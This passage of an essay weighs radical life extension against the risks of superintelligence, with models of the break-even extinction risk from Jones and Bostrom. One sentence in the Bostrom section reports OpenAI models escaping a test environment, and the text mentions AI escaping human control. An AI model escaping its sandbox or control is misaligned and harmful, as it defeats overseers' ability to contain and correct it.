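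More argues that lifespan matters little because it does not change the exponential rate of population growth. A country where people live to 90 and have four children per family will eventually outgrow one where they live to 40 and have three, but not one where they live to 40 and have five. This is correct over many generations if people have children at the same ages. Over a single century, longer lives can still add billions of people.

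Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015), in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, modelled the whole world on the assumption that treatments introduced over twenty years, beginning as early as 2020, would nearly eliminate infertility, as well as illness and death from disease. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) quotes their result for 2100, a population of 14.8 billion instead of 10.1 billion without the treatments. Both figures assume that fertility falls to 1.9 children per woman. With the treatments, the population would be 11.6 billion at a fertility of 1.0 and 20 billion at 3.0.

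De Grey, whose foundation sponsored the study, wrote that the increase was "only rather modestly" above the projection without treatment. Pomerleau (2015), in *What happens when we defeat aging*, doubted that this was fair, and 47 per cent more people is hard to call modest. Hughes and his colleagues warned that reducing the share of people who are undernourished might become nearly impossible. Fight Aging! replied that a similar model run in the 1930s would not have predicted the later rise in crop yields.

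In some countries, longer lives would help with the opposite problem, population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* projects that Bulgaria will shrink from 6.9 million people in 2021 to 5.5 million in 2050. With Japan's death rates, Bulgaria would have 6.3 million people in 2050, compared with only 5.9 million if fertility rose immediately to replacement level. At least 28 countries and territories would likewise shrink less with longer lives than with more births, and this requires only the lifespans Japan already has.

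### Pensions, power and access

Longer lives would strain pensions if people kept retiring at the same age. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85. In a population of constant size, there are about four retired people for every nine workers. If everyone lived to 150 and still retired at 65, there would be about seventeen retired people for every nine workers. To keep the original ratio, people would have to work until 110.

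Hughes and colleagues reached a similar figure, an average retirement age of 114 by 2100. Even then, public pensions would have to rise from 6 to about 14 per cent of world output. De Grey expects retirement benefits to disappear because they are for frail people and nobody would be frail. Radical life extension would require people to work for many more decades, whereas superintelligence might leave them with no paid work.

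These changes would be slow, since a person who is 65 when treatment begins would need 45 years to reach 110, but the public reaction might be much faster. De Grey predicted "pandemonium" as soon as scientists greatly extended the lives of middle-aged mice, because people would expect treatments for themselves. They might spend more on health care and leave dangerous but necessary jobs, which he thought could destabilize the world economy years before any treatment for humans existed.

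Death also redistributes wealth and power. At a real return of 3 per cent, an untouched fortune grows about fourfold in 50 years and 84-fold in 150. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2016) suggests that the well-off would keep their assets longer and that old people might vote themselves benefits at young people's expense. In Sterling's novel *Holy Fire*, as Shalizi describes it, talented young people with no outlet for their ambition plot to overthrow a world run by "gerontocrats". Term limits and wealth taxes could do part of what death does now, though the people with most to lose would be well placed to block them.

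Access would be the most immediate problem. Hughes and colleagues estimated that even the richest countries could not afford to treat everyone at $10,000 for each added year of healthy life. At $5,000, rich countries could afford it, and savings on other illnesses would eventually cover the cost. Even with a 95 per cent discount, the poorest countries would pay $250, several times what they now spend per person on all health care. De Grey warned that limiting treatment to people who could pay, as happened with AIDS drugs, would invite violence.

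### Would an endless life be tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that people would be unwise to want an endless life. His example came from a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos takes an elixir that keeps her the same age for 300 years. She becomes so bored that she stops taking it and dies. Williams distinguished desires that people have only because they are alive, such as the desire for water, from "categorical" desires, which give them a reason to stay alive. Examples are finishing a novel or seeing one's children grow up. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument, which in outline runs:

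1. Given enough time, people will satisfy each of their categorical desires or lose interest in it.
2. They will then either become intolerably bored or acquire entirely new desires.
3. Intolerable boredom gives them no reason to go on living.
4. People with entirely new desires would be so unlike their present selves that their present selves have no reason to want that future.
5. People therefore have no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

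The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the first step. He argues that people tire of some pleasures after one experience, but others, such as listening to a favourite song, stay enjoyable if enough time passes between repetitions. He also agrees with Kieran Setiya that an activity without an end point can remain compelling indefinitely, whereas a project may lose its appeal once its goal is reached. Shelly Kagan answers that someone who had seen billions of great paintings might no longer find even a new one engaging.

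David Benatar's objection to the fourth step is stronger. Adults usually have none of the ambitions they had as small children, and a child might find the adult's life strange and dull. If Williams were right, small children would have no reason to want to grow up.

The argument is weaker still against longevity escape velocity, which would not make anyone immortal, and people could stop treatment at any time, as Elina did. Tedium might eventually give them a reason to stop, but that would not justify refusing treatment at 60.

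### Five errors in print

*Time*'s 2011 cover gave 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, as the date for the end of death. Kurzweil now expects escape velocity in 2032. At the death rates assumed earlier, someone who was 65 when the issue came out had about a 45 per cent chance of living to 2032, but only a 6 per cent chance of living to 2045.

Evidence for one event can be mistaken for evidence for the other, just as dates can. In *Fantastic Voyage*, Kurzweil and Grossman supported their plan for living longer with Kurzweil's general law of progress, which he based mainly on the falling price of computing. Medicine has not followed the same curve. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheaper computing may yet reverse this trend, but evidence that it had done so would have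 to come from patients.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used AI's potential medical benefits to argue against slowing it down. He wrote that any slowdown would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The prospect of cures is relevant to how much risk people should accept, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. A machine that could cure cancer might still escape human control. Andreessen also treats all AI alike, although a specialized system that designs drugs need not resemble a superintelligence.

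In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski used belief in immortality as an argument against concern about AI risk. He said that anyone persuaded by AI risk must adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", including beliefs in tiny machines that could make anything and in an end to death. But the argument that people might lose control of a superintelligence would be just as strong if every human were certain to die by 90. Cegłowski's better objections in the same talk, such as the difficulty of defining intelligence, address that argument directly.

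The opposite mistake is to dismiss research on ageing because runaway AI sounds absurd. Few writers argue this outright, but Carrico makes the mistake easier on his blog by treating superintelligence, "superlongevity" and "superabundance" as parts of one quasi-religious way of talking about technology. He does not oppose medical research, and his objections to de Grey do not depend on the comparison. But a reader who accepts the grouping might reject work on ageing without looking at any biology.

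The United Nations' brief *The biology of aging* (2025) gives better grounds for doubt, which don't depend on what machines will do. It reports that some scientists think the field's optimism owes more to a desire for funding than to results in people. Kuruc and Manley's opposing case doesn't depend on machines either. They argue that misconceptions leave the field short of money, and that delaying ageing would bring enormous benefits because the same number of people would live more and better years.

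### An equivocal argument, step by step

The reasoning that *Time*'s cover encourages can be written as an argument:

1. The steady fall in the price of computing shows that the singularity will arrive by 2045.
2. Nobody who lives to see the singularity need die of old age.
3. Therefore, nobody who lives to 2045 need die of old age.

The conclusion follows if "singularity" means the same thing in both premises. The table tries three meanings.

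| Meaning of "singularity" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Plausible, if someone chooses a threshold | False, because people could age as before while technology advanced |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Unproven, because cheap hardware is not enough | Unproven, because the machines might not cure ageing |
| Longevity escape velocity | Unsupported, because computing prices do not measure death rates | Close to true by definition, if progress continues |

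No row makes both premises plausible. The argument seems convincing only because a reader takes the first premise in the sense of accelerating change and the second in the sense of escape velocity. With those senses named, it becomes:

1. The steady fall in the price of computing shows that technological change will pass some chosen speed by 2045.
2. Once medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy every year, and keeps doing so, people who are not already frail need not die of old age.
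3. Therefore, people who live to 2045 and are not already frail need not die of old age.

The conclusion no longer follows, because nothing connects the speed of technological change with what medicine can do. The missing premise is that faster change will bring escape velocity by 2045, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Superintelligence could fill the gap only if every step from the machine to widely available treatment succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time, and that each of the four later steps (knowledge, therapies, trials and access) has an 80 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all five succeed is then about 25 per cent, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

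## When it is right to weigh the two together

Superintelligence and longer life are separate events, but it is right to weigh them together when the argument is that one would cause the other. If superintelligence would end ageing, people would die during any delay who could otherwise have lived, so a single decision about AI would affect both. Andreessen left out how large the risk might be when he made this argument. More careful versions include an estimate of the risk and consider how much extra life would justify it.

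### The break-even risk

Suppose that a person has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or give that person 1,000 years. If the chance of death is x, launching it gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,000 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below

1 − 40/1,000 = 96%

This answer depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. A 40-year-old who lived to 150, the age in Amodei's forecast, would have 110 years left, and the break-even risk would be 64 per cent. The break-even risk also depends on how long the person could expect to live without superintelligence. If human researchers have a 20 per cent chance of providing the 1,000 years anyway, the person already expects 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 40 = 232 years, and the break-even risk is 77 per cent.

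Every year of life, even the 900th, has the same value in these figures. In the last column of the table, each year is instead worth 3 per cent less than the year before.

| What superintelligence offers someone with 40 years left | All years count equally | Later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 96% | 30% |
| 110 years | 64% | 27% |
| 60 years | 33% | 16% |
| 1,000 years, with a 20% chance of getting them anyway | 77% | 24% |
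| A 10% chance of 1,000 years, otherwise 40 | 71% | 4% |

The last row also describes a world in which one person in ten can get the treatment. If all years count equally, a small chance of an enormous lifespan can justify almost any risk, much as an infinite reward does in Pascal's argument for believing in God. If later years count for less, a lifespan of 1,000 years is worth little more than one of 110.

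Few people value all years equally. Most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the bet is fair if all years count equally. Some also think that a life is complete after about seventy years. Bostrom replies that this view probably confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients clearly valued the time they had left, but the study did not cover living for centuries.

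### How much risk wealth would justify

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Charles Jones, one of the economists who worked out the conditions under which automation would produce a true singularity, asked how much risk that would justify. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year it is used. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration.

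Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the model, a year of AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, so another year is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption (10 divided by 1). People reach that point sooner if extra consumption quickly loses its value to them. Economists measure how quickly this happens with a number called γ (gamma).

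If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare cannot rise above a certain ceiling, however much people consume. They would then use AI for four and a half years, become 57 per cent richer and accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they would not use AI at all in either case.

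Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the start and allows AI to lower the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" means a finite-time singularity that arrives immediately, and halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
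|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing, and much of economics assumes a higher value. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per cent, but a doubled lifespan justifies a risk of more than 25 per cent. Extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling, whereas longer life and extinction both change people's chances of being alive, so longer life can directly offset the risk of extinction. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends almost entirely on longer life.

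### Now, later or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation is not safe either. He considers only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would be that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a mean remaining life of roughly 1,400 years.

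On these assumptions, immediately launching superintelligence gives people more years of life on average than never launching it, if the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

The figure of 97 per cent is a poor guide to action, because people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom supposes that the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. If people die at the yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best delay in years is

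t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait as long as another year of research does more for their chances than that year's deaths take away. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent. In the model, 1 person in 40 dies during a year's delay and loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by two percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about two points.

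If research cuts the 20 per cent risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years. Very slow progress favours launching sooner, because waiting reduces the risk so little. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by only 1 per cent of its value a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. But if each later year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice in the model is to wait 29 years.

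The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year so that people have an average of 40 years left, but most real deaths come late in life. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1 person in 130 dies each year. With that death rate, the formula gives a best delay of about eleven years, instead of eight months, for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The true figure would be somewhat lower because people would grow older during the delay.

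The effect of delay also varies greatly with age. An 83-year-old has a 1 in 16 chance of dying within a year at the death rates assumed earlier, so a year's delay lowers that person's chance of benefiting by five percentage points if the launch carries a 20 per cent risk. For a 35-year-old, the reduction is less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

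In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research advances fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The best course in these models is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. That result depends on rates of progress that nobody has measured. Studying a powerful system can also be dangerous, as OpenAI found when its models escaped from a test environment.

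Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move into secret or military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Computing power might also build up during a pause and cause a more sudden jump when the pause ended. These risks are reasons to compare particular kinds of delay, but they do not show that speed is safer.

Someone can expect great medical benefits from AI and still want to slow it down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He still calls for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

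### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, leaves them out, although in 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays lowered the risk. A reader of the paper's forum version reran its simple model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, this change alone moved the launch from eight months away to eleven years away. In the model, people would still live another 1,008 years on average.

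Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, but that those interests may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation alone cannot show when to launch.

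Concern for future people is a reason to want superintelligence eventually, but not to hurry. If it arrived a century late, everyone born after that would still live longer. Jones seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When he gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. But he compares using AI with never using it, rather than with using it later.

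Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he acknowledges many would disagree. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains one way the two differ. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

### A risk that other people did not choose

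The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that, while a patient can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. He argues that developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a similar demand from tens of thousands of people, who signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

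When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the consequences can help whoever makes the decision. He also expected that the decision would probably not come from the most legitimate process. His answer explains why the calculation might be useful, but it doesn't establish that anyone has the right to act on it.

A stronger reply is that delay also affects people who did not choose it, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. Their wishes should count, but so should the wishes of people who would refuse the benefit, as most Americans in the Pew survey said they would.

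### Research on ageing without superintelligence

Governments and donors could fund research on ageing directly. If launching superintelligence now carried a 20 per cent risk, and that risk fell by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be eight months at current death rates. If the research cut death rates by 90 per cent, the best delay would be almost 24 years, and the risk at launch would be below 2 per cent. The success of de Grey's repair treatments would therefore remove much of the reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

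Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay. One reader complained that Bostrom had modelled progress in AI safety in detail but never estimated how likely the breakthrough was. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counted this as another reason to pause late instead of early.

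No drug has yet been proven to work against ageing, so the 20 per cent chance in the break-even calculation may be too high. But direct research on ageing does not expose anyone to the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and even a modest chance that it succeeds reduces how much of that risk is worth taking.

### What an honest version must state

"Delay costs lives" is shorthand for an argument with at least six premises, each of which needs its own support:

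1. If superintelligence does not kill everyone, it will lengthen most people's lives by a stated number of years.
2. Without it, those people have only a stated chance of getting the extra years.
3. Launching now carries a stated risk of extinction, which each year of delay would lower by a stated amount.
4. Distant years of life are worth as much as near ones, or less by a stated rate.
5. Only people who are alive now count, or future generations count to a stated degree.
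6. The people who make the decision have the right to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

Someone who accepts that superintelligence would end ageing can still reject an early launch by disputing any of the other five.
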